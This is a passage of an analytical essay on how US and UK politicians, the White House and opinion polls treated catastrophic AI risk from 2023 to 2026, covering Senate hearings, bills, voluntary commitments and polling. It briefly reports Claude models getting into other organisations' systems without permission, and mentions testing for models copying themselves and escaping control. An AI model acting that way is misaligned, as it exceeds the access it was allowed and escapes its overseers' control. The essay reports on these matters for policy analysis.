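Sam Altman testified at the first hearing with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychology professor known for criticising current AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists 13 senators as present, including four from outside the subcommittee. The session lasted almost three hours.

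Blumenthal opened with a recording in which a software clone of his voice, made from his speeches, read words written by ChatGPT. He then listed harms such as disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud, and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

He then read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," he added, and asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was. Altman answered about jobs, saying he expected GPT-4 to automate some of them entirely and create better ones. He advised the senators to think of it as "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery talked about training workers.

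Marcus returned to the original sentence, telling the subcommittee that he did not think Altman's worst fear was unemployment and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He still did not mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed the statement warning of it.

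Blumenthal may have misunderstood the sentence or been offering Altman a gentler reading of it. Either way, his question was about employment, though someone could mistakenly count it as an instance of existential risk being raised in the Senate.

The other senators' subjects were similar.

| Senator | Main subjects on 16 May | Closest approach to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | Jobs, accuracy labels, privacy | Asked when self-aware AI might arrive |
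| Hawley (R) | Manipulation of voters, advertising, lawsuits | Asked whether AI would resemble the printing press or the atom bomb |
| Durbin (D) | Lessons of social media, international rules | None |
| Blackburn (R) | Songwriters' rights, privacy | None |
| Klobuchar (D) | False election information, local news | None |
| Graham (R) | Liability, licences, armed drones | Compared AI licences with those for nuclear plants |
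| Coons (D) | Values built into models, elections, China | Mentioned proliferation |
| Kennedy (R) | Which rules the witnesses would write | Supposed that someone might use AI to "kill all of us" |
| Hirono (D) | Harmful content, licences | Said that artificial general intelligence could do major harm |
| Padilla (D) | Languages other than English, bias | None |
| Ossoff (D) | Legal definitions, policing, children | None |
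| Booker (D) | Concentration of corporate power | None |
| Welch (D) | A new agency, disinformation | None |

John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only senator who described mass death. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that their lack of understanding might not stop them from regulating it harmfully, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone, deliberately or not. He then asked each witness for two or three specific rules.

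Altman and Marcus made the hearing's most concrete proposals on catastrophic risk. Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, an agency with the power to recall products, and more money for safety research.

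Near the end, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he did not think AI had reached that point yet. Altman also thought it appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks, but he wanted senators to discuss more capable systems too. Nobody used the word "extinction" during the hearing.

Altman told Cory Booker that when OpenAI began, the idea that AGI was even possible had been far outside the "Overton window", and that this had "shifted a lot". The hearing is more informative about the window in Overton's narrower sense, because the senators discussed three policies that differ greatly in how much they would restrict AI companies.

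### A licence, a lawsuit or a pause

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina pressed for a licence that an agency could issue and take away, and Altman and Marcus agreed. Peter Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that the country "absolutely" had to have an agency. Richard Durbin, the committee's chair, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

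Hawley said he distrusted agencies because the industries they regulate usually capture them. He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Blumenthal was open to a new agency but warned that the companies would "run circles" around it if it lacked money and scientific expertise.

Hawley also asked about the pause letter. Marcus had signed it, but said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and would focus on delaying very large-scale release until developers had shown their models were safe. Altman objected to a pause of fixed length and preferred safety standards. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal compared a pause to "sticking our head in the sand" while adversaries moved ahead. Booker said nobody was pausing, and Marcus agreed.

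In May 2023 a Republican and several Democrats spoke warmly of Altman's proposal for a federal licence for AI models, a fairly strict policy. None of the 13 senators argued for the pause the letter had proposed. Hawley came closest when he asked whether stopping development would help people write safety standards. If the Overton window had widened, it had widened enough to include licensing but not a pause.

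### 25 July: "human extinction"

The second hearing took place eight weeks after the extinction statement was published. The witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement; Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had spent most of the previous decade working on how to control AI. Blumenthal now used the word "extinction" twice in his opening statement, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) for that day. He said that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept telling him AI was "scary", and that the image of an out-of-control machine, copying itself and perhaps creating viruses, held their attention.

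Later he imagined a superhuman AI that decided on its own to contaminate Washington's water supply, and asked whether people could develop countermeasures. He also asked about "safety brakes" for shutting down a system, mandatory accident reporting, and the danger of releasing powerful models for anyone to use.

Amodei testified that Anthropic had spent six months studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. He said current systems could supply some of the knowledge these people lack, though unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that systems would supply all of it within two to three years. Bengio, who also testified, thought good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but he did not explain how he calculated this.

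In his opening statement, Russell recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Russell said it was as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and humanity had sent an out-of-office reply. He asked for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, the recall of systems that break the rules, and a kill switch that must operate if an AI breaks into other computers or copies itself.

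People worried about existential risk were impressed. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on the EA Forum, was planned as a handful of relevant quotations, as for the May hearing, but there were so many that it became a partial transcript. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the "substantive discussion of existential risks" by witnesses and senators in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023).

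Both selected the relevant passages. In the full transcript, Blumenthal made almost all the senators' remarks on the subject. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election videos and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and complained that the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect chip production, and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT.

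Only five senators attended, compared with 13 in May. Blumenthal said many members were flying back to Washington that day, so the drop may mean little. The choice of witnesses probably explains much of the change in subject. But a chairman chooses witnesses partly for what they will say, and Blumenthal evidently no longer thought it embarrassing to discuss human extinction in public.

The senators' press releases are a useful check because they show what each office thought worth telling voters. After the May hearing, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, emphasised election integrity and company liability. His office's July release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlighted supply chains, jobs moving abroad and Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms. *Blumenthal Questions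 Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, quoted his warning to "beware" of what AI would do if nobody controlled it, then began its account of the questions with election security.

### What a hearing costs a senator

Holding a hearing is weak evidence that a senator would be willing to oppose AI companies, particularly when the best-known company has come to ask for regulation. A hearing takes staff time and a few hours of the chair's day, but it requires no vote, and senators can attend, ask about a local industry and leave. They may also get press coverage and a reputation for taking a new problem seriously.

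Senators have limited time, so a long series of hearings shows that they gave the subject priority over others. The law firm Crowell, in *The Future is Here* (2023), counted the July session as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, reported that two Senate subcommittees held AI hearings on 12 September. The hearings continued in September 2024, when Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from former employees of AI companies, including William Saunders of OpenAI, according to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*.

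It was unclear whether the hearings would lead to laws. One of Barnett's readers had asked how often bursts of political talk end in action, and in July Hawley said the real question was whether Congress would "actually do anything". Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on social media, and Chris Coons said it had also failed to deliver a privacy law, even though industry had been asking for one. These are only two cases, but they suggest that neither hearings nor a company's request for regulation is enough to produce a law.

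Hearings are better evidence of what individual senators care about. Blackburn asked about musicians and privacy at both hearings, and her interest in those issues mattered two years later.

### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, held nine private "AI Insight Forums". More than 60 senators attended the first, on 13 September, where the guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that all of them had raised their hands. Hawley did not attend because he objected to the meeting being private.

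One of the two sessions on 6 December was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The participants included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, as well as prominent sceptics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng. An invitation to MIRI from the Senate's majority leader was remarkable to people who had been nervous about mentioning AI takeover in March. It was weaker evidence about policy, because the session was closed and senators didn't have to defend any position in public.

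The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which senators did not have to vote on. It proposed raising federal spending on non-defence AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. It was much less definite about catastrophic risk. It encouraged Senate committees to work out when the government should require tests of a model before release, and to support better ways of assessing the risks of AGI.

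The roadmap listed extreme risks among the subjects for Congress to consider, where they had seldom appeared before. It proposed a specific amount of money for promoting AI, but no specific rule yet for restraining it. This is roughly what one would expect if politicians found it safe to discuss the danger but still politically risky to burden the industry.

### Many bills and few laws

Hawley said in May that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing". He was right about the public's interest, but Congress had been discussing AI for years. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it in November 2016, where Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified. Stanford University's AI Index counted 506 mentions of AI in congressional documents in the 2019–20 Congress, and 295 in 2021 alone.

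The number of AI bills in Congress did rise, from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to the same index. In September 2024 MIT Technology Review, using a narrower list from the Brennan Center for Justice, found more than 120 before Congress. Three dealt with robocalls and two with biological risks from AI. When that Congress ended in January 2025, it had put some AI provisions into its annual defence laws but had passed nothing requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them, obtain a licence or accept liability.

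Bills are easy to introduce, and most fail whatever their subject, so the low number of laws is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Proposals with committed sponsors in both parties are better evidence, and the best example came from Blumenthal and Hawley.

On 8 September 2023 the two senators published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses, would need a licence from an independent oversight body. People harmed by AI could sue, and the government would limit exports of advanced AI to adversaries. The framework combined the agency Graham and Welch had wanted with the lawsuits Hawley had wanted. On 12 September Blumenthal's subcommittee held a hearing on it, and the witnesses included Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

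The senators never turned the licensing plan into a bill in that Congress. In June 2023 they had introduced a narrower bill that would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote, but Ted Cruz of Texas objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request.

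In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced a bill that covered only extreme risks, such as AI that helps people make biological or nuclear weapons. Romney retired the next month, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for the most advanced models, and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for releasing one without taking part. Its subject was now plainly catastrophic risk, including loss of control. The proposal no longer included a new licensing agency, but the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

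The senators' persistence is better evidence than either hearing. Both kept working on the problem for more than two years, through a change of president and of Senate majority, and Hawley did so even though his own party's administration opposed heavy regulation of AI. They could not show that a majority of their colleagues would join them.

### The vote of 99 to 1

Senators cast a recorded vote on AI regulation on 1 July 2025. The House of Representatives had included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a large budget bill. Cruz championed a Senate version that used federal broadband money to press states to comply. AI companies and White House technology advisers wanted one national approach, or at least to prevent fifty different ones. Blackburn negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then abandoned the compromise and proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to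 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

Voting to remove the ban was politically riskier than attending a hearing, at least for Republicans, because a powerful industry and their own administration wanted it. The vote also had an immediate effect, since states remained free to enforce their laws. But the margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the ban. It was likely to fail once Blackburn had changed sides, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

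The vote was mainly about concerns other than catastrophic risk. Blackburn said she was concerned that the ban would stop states from protecting children, musicians and other creators, whose interests she had defended in the hearings. Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington. Some opponents of the ban did fear dangerous AI, but others could oppose it without sharing that fear. The vote is evidence about the Overton window because it showed that shielding AI companies from all state regulation had become hard for a senator to defend. It did not show what senators would require those companies to do.

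### The bills of 2026

Russell asked the Senate for a kill switch in 2023. In July 2026 two members of the House, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could also order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

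By September 2026, Kennedy, who had raised the possibility in 2023 that someone might use AI to kill everyone, had a bill called the AI Emergency Button Act. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that he sought unanimous consent for it and failed. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), a conservative commentary that approved of the result, named the Kentucky Republican Rand Paul as the senator who objected. Paul wanted a better understanding of AI regulation first, which is close to Kennedy's own 2023 worry about ignorant lawmakers. Because one objection defeats such a request, the episode does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

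The most radical proposal came a week later, when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for permanently banning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and creating a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development, according to a critical November 2026 article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

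In 2023, the senators who spoke about a pause dismissed it as unrealistic. By 2026, Sanders had sponsored both a pause and a permanent ban. He has spent decades proposing measures that most of his colleagues will not support, so his sponsorship is weak evidence of what a typical senator can safely support. Kennedy's bill and the Lieu–Moran bill are more modest but probably better evidence that the Overton window has moved, because Republicans sponsored them and they would give someone the power to turn off an AI system.

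None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Casar has said his priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

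## What did the statements of presidents and prime ministers commit anyone to?

Several heads of government warned about AI in 2023, and strategists counted their statements as signs that the politics had changed. A head of government can give such a warning without asking anyone, while a senator with a bill has to persuade colleagues. A leader can easily name a risk without endorsing it as her own view, and even one who sincerely endorses it may not promise to do anything about it.

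### From laughter to loss of control

On 30 March 2023, the day after the pause letter reached the press, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, she pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022, and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, and he asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre thanked him for the drama, said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and mentioned the comprehensive process five times in all.

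The LessWrong thread *Widening Overton Window* listed this exchange among its hopeful signs. The exchange showed that a reporter could ask the question on television, but Jean-Pierre gave no opinion on the risk, and the one document she cited was older than ChatGPT.

Five weeks later, on 4 May, President Biden dropped in on a meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. He told them that their work "has enormous potential and enormous danger", Fortune (2023) reported. MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* reported that he also hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society. Biden did not say what the danger was. In its official account, the White House (2023) listed risks to "safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs, and democratic values". A worried reader could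 take "enormous danger" to include extinction, but nothing in the list required that reading.

The word "existential" entered official language on 24 May, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published as the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), recorded that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". An EA Forum post reported this as *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*. The statement only mentioned these threats, without indicating how likely Sunak thought they were. It came six days before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, so Sunak was not simply repeating the Center's statement.

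The next two leaders could cite that statement. On 12 June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war (Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). He added, "We must take those warnings seriously," which is weaker than saying that the warnings were correct. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament not to underestimate the "very real threats" from AI, and then read out the extinction statement in full (von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Her annual address is the EU's most prominent political speech, so it gave a small non-profit's one-sentence statement considerably more prominence.

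Sunak went further on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society in London. He too quoted the extinction statement, and he said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely. He thought this unlikely, acknowledged that some experts believed it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he considered the consequences grave enough to justify preparing.

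Six days later, in a speech at the US embassy in London, Harris described AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons as threats to humanity's existence and said they demanded global action. She then argued that other harms were also existential for the people who suffered them, and gave the example of an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

The strongest evidence in the leaders' statements that the window had moved comes from comparing the same speaker or office over time. The White House went from laughter in March to Harris's speech in November, and the same prime minister went from two words in a joint statement to a full passage in a speech of his own. Both changes took about seven months or less. The sequence as a whole is weaker evidence because it jumps between speakers with different jobs, so it could simply reflect who happened to speak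 when.

The change in Britain's position in 2023 looks smaller when compared with its earlier policy. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 already said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence whose goals did not match human ones. Few people noticed that sentence, but by October 2023 a prime minister was willing to say something similar on camera. Guterres moved further. He reminded the Security Council in July 2023 that he had spoken about AI six years earlier (Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*), but the effects he recalled predicting then were on development, work and the social fabric.

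Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak all relied on the experts' authority. A politician who quotes hundreds of scientists is unlikely to look foolish, and Yudkowsky had thought that fear of looking foolish kept people in the smoky room. The extinction statement therefore served partly as a fire alarm. If the danger later came to seem silly, the speakers could also say they had only reported what others believed.

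### What the speakers promised

| Statement in 2023 | Extreme risk named? | Speaker's own view? | Act promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House briefing, 30 March | Only by the reporter | No | None beyond the existing process | Biden's executive order, seven months later |
| Biden, 4 May | "Enormous danger", unspecified | Yes, but vague | None | Company commitments in July |
| Sunak, 24 May | "Existential threats" | Unclear | £100 million for a taskforce | The taskforce grew into an institute |
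| Guterres, 12 June | Existential threat | Urged others to heed the warnings | An advisory body | He launched it in October |
| Von der Leyen, 13 September | Extinction | Partly | Rapid adoption of the EU's AI Act; a push for a global panel | The act became law in 2024; the UN created a scientific panel in 2025 |
| Sunak, 26 October | Extinction and loss of control | Yes, as unlikely but grave | A safety institute, but no rush to regulate | The institute opened |

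To their credit, the speakers kept most of these promises, but they had promised things largely within their own power. Guterres announced his plan for a high-level advisory body in June, according to the Ghana News Agency's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’*, and he later launched it (*António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*). The body could recommend measures to governments but could not require anything of them.

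Sunak's government did commit £100 million, but it had announced the money in April, a month before he met the executives. The taskforce it funded was meant both to improve approaches to AI safety and to help Britain use AI in public services, so the sum overstates what he was spending on existential threats.

Von der Leyen's speech is the only one of the six connected to a binding law. Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* reports that she wanted the EU to adopt the AI Act "as soon as possible". The Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, however, so the alarm of 2023 cannot have prompted it. She also called for a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts modelled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA (2023)), and for minimum global standards of safe and ethical use (Digital Watch's *European Commission president says Europe should lead efforts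 towards AI global framework*). She offered AI companies access to Europe's supercomputers to train models, and apparently saw no conflict between this and the extinction warning she had just read out.

None of the six statements imposed a new duty on an AI company. Sunak wrote his May statement jointly with three of these companies. In a later speech he spoke the most plainly of the leaders about losing control of AI, but he also said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something the government did not yet understand. That position is defensible, but it means the speech is evidence of which dangers a prime minister could discuss, and hardly any evidence that he could restrict the companies without serious political damage.

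Biden's words were vaguer than Sunak's, but in June Fortune reported that the office of Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, was preparing federal action on AI and that top officials were meeting two or three times a week. Senior officials have little spare time, so the meetings are better evidence of intent than Biden's phrase "enormous danger".

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The first result came on 21 July, less than four months after the laughter in the briefing room. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included letting outsiders as well as their own staff test models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. The tests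 were to cover whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could copy itself, which would be a sign of a model escaping control.

These commitments were firmer than a speech but weaker than a law. The companies made them publicly, and they were specific enough for an outsider to check, unlike a warning of "enormous danger". But they carried no penalty for breaking them, and most applied only to future models more powerful than the best then available. Companies also had a reason to like them, since they could cite a record of good behaviour to argue against regulation.

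Eight more companies joined in September 2023. The White House announced Apple's addition a year later in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail, so the true figure for weights is probably higher.

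The companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Congress has passed no such regulation, so by their own terms the commitments should still apply. When Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, he did not need to revoke the commitments, because they had no legal force. That March the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed its reference to the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a new section to say so. No official body was responsible for tracking the commitments, so they could lapse without anyone deciding to break them.

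### New leaders, new subject

Vice President J. D. Vance told delegates at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. A year later, the White House science adviser recalled with pride that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

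In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan, which declared that America was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes Trump as writing in the plan that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power". But Biden's officials might have written some of the plan's 103 recommendations, such as testing advanced models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons, and funding research on how to control AI. The officials who drafted the recommendations were still concerned about dangerous models, even though leaders no longer raised that concern in their speeches.

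Britain's tone changed less sharply. Keir Starmer, whose Labour Party defeated Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, told London Tech Week in June 2026 that he would not "remove the guardrails completely" (UK government's *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026)). He warned of communities being left behind, wealth and power ending up in fewer hands, and children being less safe online. These concerns are serious, but very different from the loss of control over AI that Sunak had warned about.

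Elections do not fully explain the change, because the mood evidently shifted among leaders who kept their jobs too. Von der Leyen, who stayed in office throughout, announced a plan at the Paris summit to raise €200 billion for investment in AI.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name does not refer specifically to machines far cleverer than people.

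The accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and ensure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

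Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It created no legal duties, although it included a statement that laws might eventually make sense. Tom Wheeler objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it let the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

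The accord closely resembles Biden's commitments of July 2023. Both are voluntary, rely partly on outside checks, cover biological and cyber risks, and set no penalty. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed both. The main additions are the board committee and the signature of Elon Musk, whose company xAI had not joined in 2023. The administration had taken office determined to stop talking about safety, but twenty months later it held roughly the same position as its predecessor.

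Basu describes the accord as the US government's response to an alarming series of AI safety failures. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Mascellino connects the accord's clause on hacking to these cases and to similar disclosures by Meta and OpenAI. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, so he may also have wanted an easy alternative to regulation. That would explain why he chose a voluntary pact, but he would hardly have needed any pact if nobody had been alarmed.

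The six signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards, Mascellino reports. Shared standards would make it easier to see whether a company had complied, although the companies would be writing them for themselves.

### Burnham's tipping point

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Labour prime minister in the third week of July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). At first, his government spoke about AI mainly as a means of growth. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted to "reindustrialise with AI" (UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*).

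In September an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would threaten human survival within ten years at more than 10 per cent. When questioned in Parliament, Burnham replied mildly that AI posed risks to national security but could also be "the source of solutions to keeping us safer" (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). That month he also offered to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

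On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). In the official text, the UK government's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Sunak had called loss of control unlikely and told people not to worry, whereas Burnham, speaking in his own words, described it as approaching.

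His promises were more definite than Sunak's in some respects. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and committed Britain to seeking a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit it will host in November 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. A recent budget had also added £500 million, but that covers testing advanced AI, improving cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the total gives little indication of how much would go to testing.

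Burnham announced no law to control the companies that build the most advanced models. The bill he promised to pass is about defending essential services against cyberattack. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered the government's AI Security Institute to help evaluate their models. Such requests have limits. The Financial Times had reported in September that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, also doubted the timetable, based on Burnham's first four months in office.

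Shortly before Burnham spoke, someone had attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, and he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had made it possible. The AI Security Institute had also recently written to him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

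The new governments in Washington and London therefore dropped their predecessors' language about catastrophic risk. Leaders used it again when events gave them a reason to, and both Trump and Burnham changed their tone while in office, so events explain the shifts better than the views of whoever had won power. This conclusion is tentative because there are few leaders to compare, and most of them were reacting to the same companies and models, so they are not independent cases.

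Sunak's October 2023 speech may have had a lasting effect on what Burnham said in 2026. The institute Sunak promised in that speech, since slightly renamed, briefed Burnham. Burnham also spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend, but both run companies that sell the technology. Without the institute, he would have had to rely much more on their account of the danger.

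## What did the opinion polls measure?

If Lehman is right that politicians mostly follow the public, opinion polls should be better evidence about the Overton window than a senator's question or a prime minister's speech. AI risk strategists quoted several polls in 2023, and each seemed to show that the public was worried and wanted AI to slow down. But the share of Americans who appeared to fear for the human race ranged from 46 to 76 per cent across the polls.

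### Where the 55 per cent came from

One of the earliest figures strategists cited came from Monmouth University (2023), whose polling institute sponsored its own telephone survey of 805 randomly selected adults between 26 and 30 January. Interviewers asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Twenty-five per cent were very worried and 30 per cent somewhat worried. Strategists repeated this as 55 per cent of Americans seeing AI as an existential threat, which is a stronger claim than being at least somewhat worried that it could eventually become one.

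Monmouth University had asked the question before. *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that 16 per cent of 1,005 adults were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried, 44 per cent in total. The two surveys' margins of error, 3.1 and 5.7 points, combine to about 6.5 points for the difference between them, so the rise of 11 points is probably real. Few other figures from spring 2023 could be compared with an earlier one.

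The events that strategists cited cannot have caused the rise in worry between Monmouth's two surveys, because Monmouth finished its interviews six weeks before the release of GPT-4 and two months before the pause letter reached the press. The surveys were almost eight years apart, so they cannot show when worry grew. ChatGPT was already two months old in January 2023, but people who had heard a lot about recent AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing.

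Answers to most of Monmouth's other questions hardly changed. The share who thought AI would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 per cent in 2015 to 73 per cent in 2023, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good went from 42 to 41 per cent. When another pollster asked Americans about harm and good in 1987, 39 per cent expected more harm. Pessimism about AI was evidently common among Americans decades before people spoke of a shift in the Overton window.

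The order of the questions may also have affected the answers in 2023. Shortly before asking about extinction, Monmouth's interviewers asked about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack and about machines that oversee safety at nuclear power plants.

### Why YouGov found both 61 and 69 per cent for a pause

On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter made the news, the polling company YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults online. Nineteen per cent were very concerned that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" and 27 per cent were somewhat concerned, which adds up to the 46 per cent that people in AI safety quoted.

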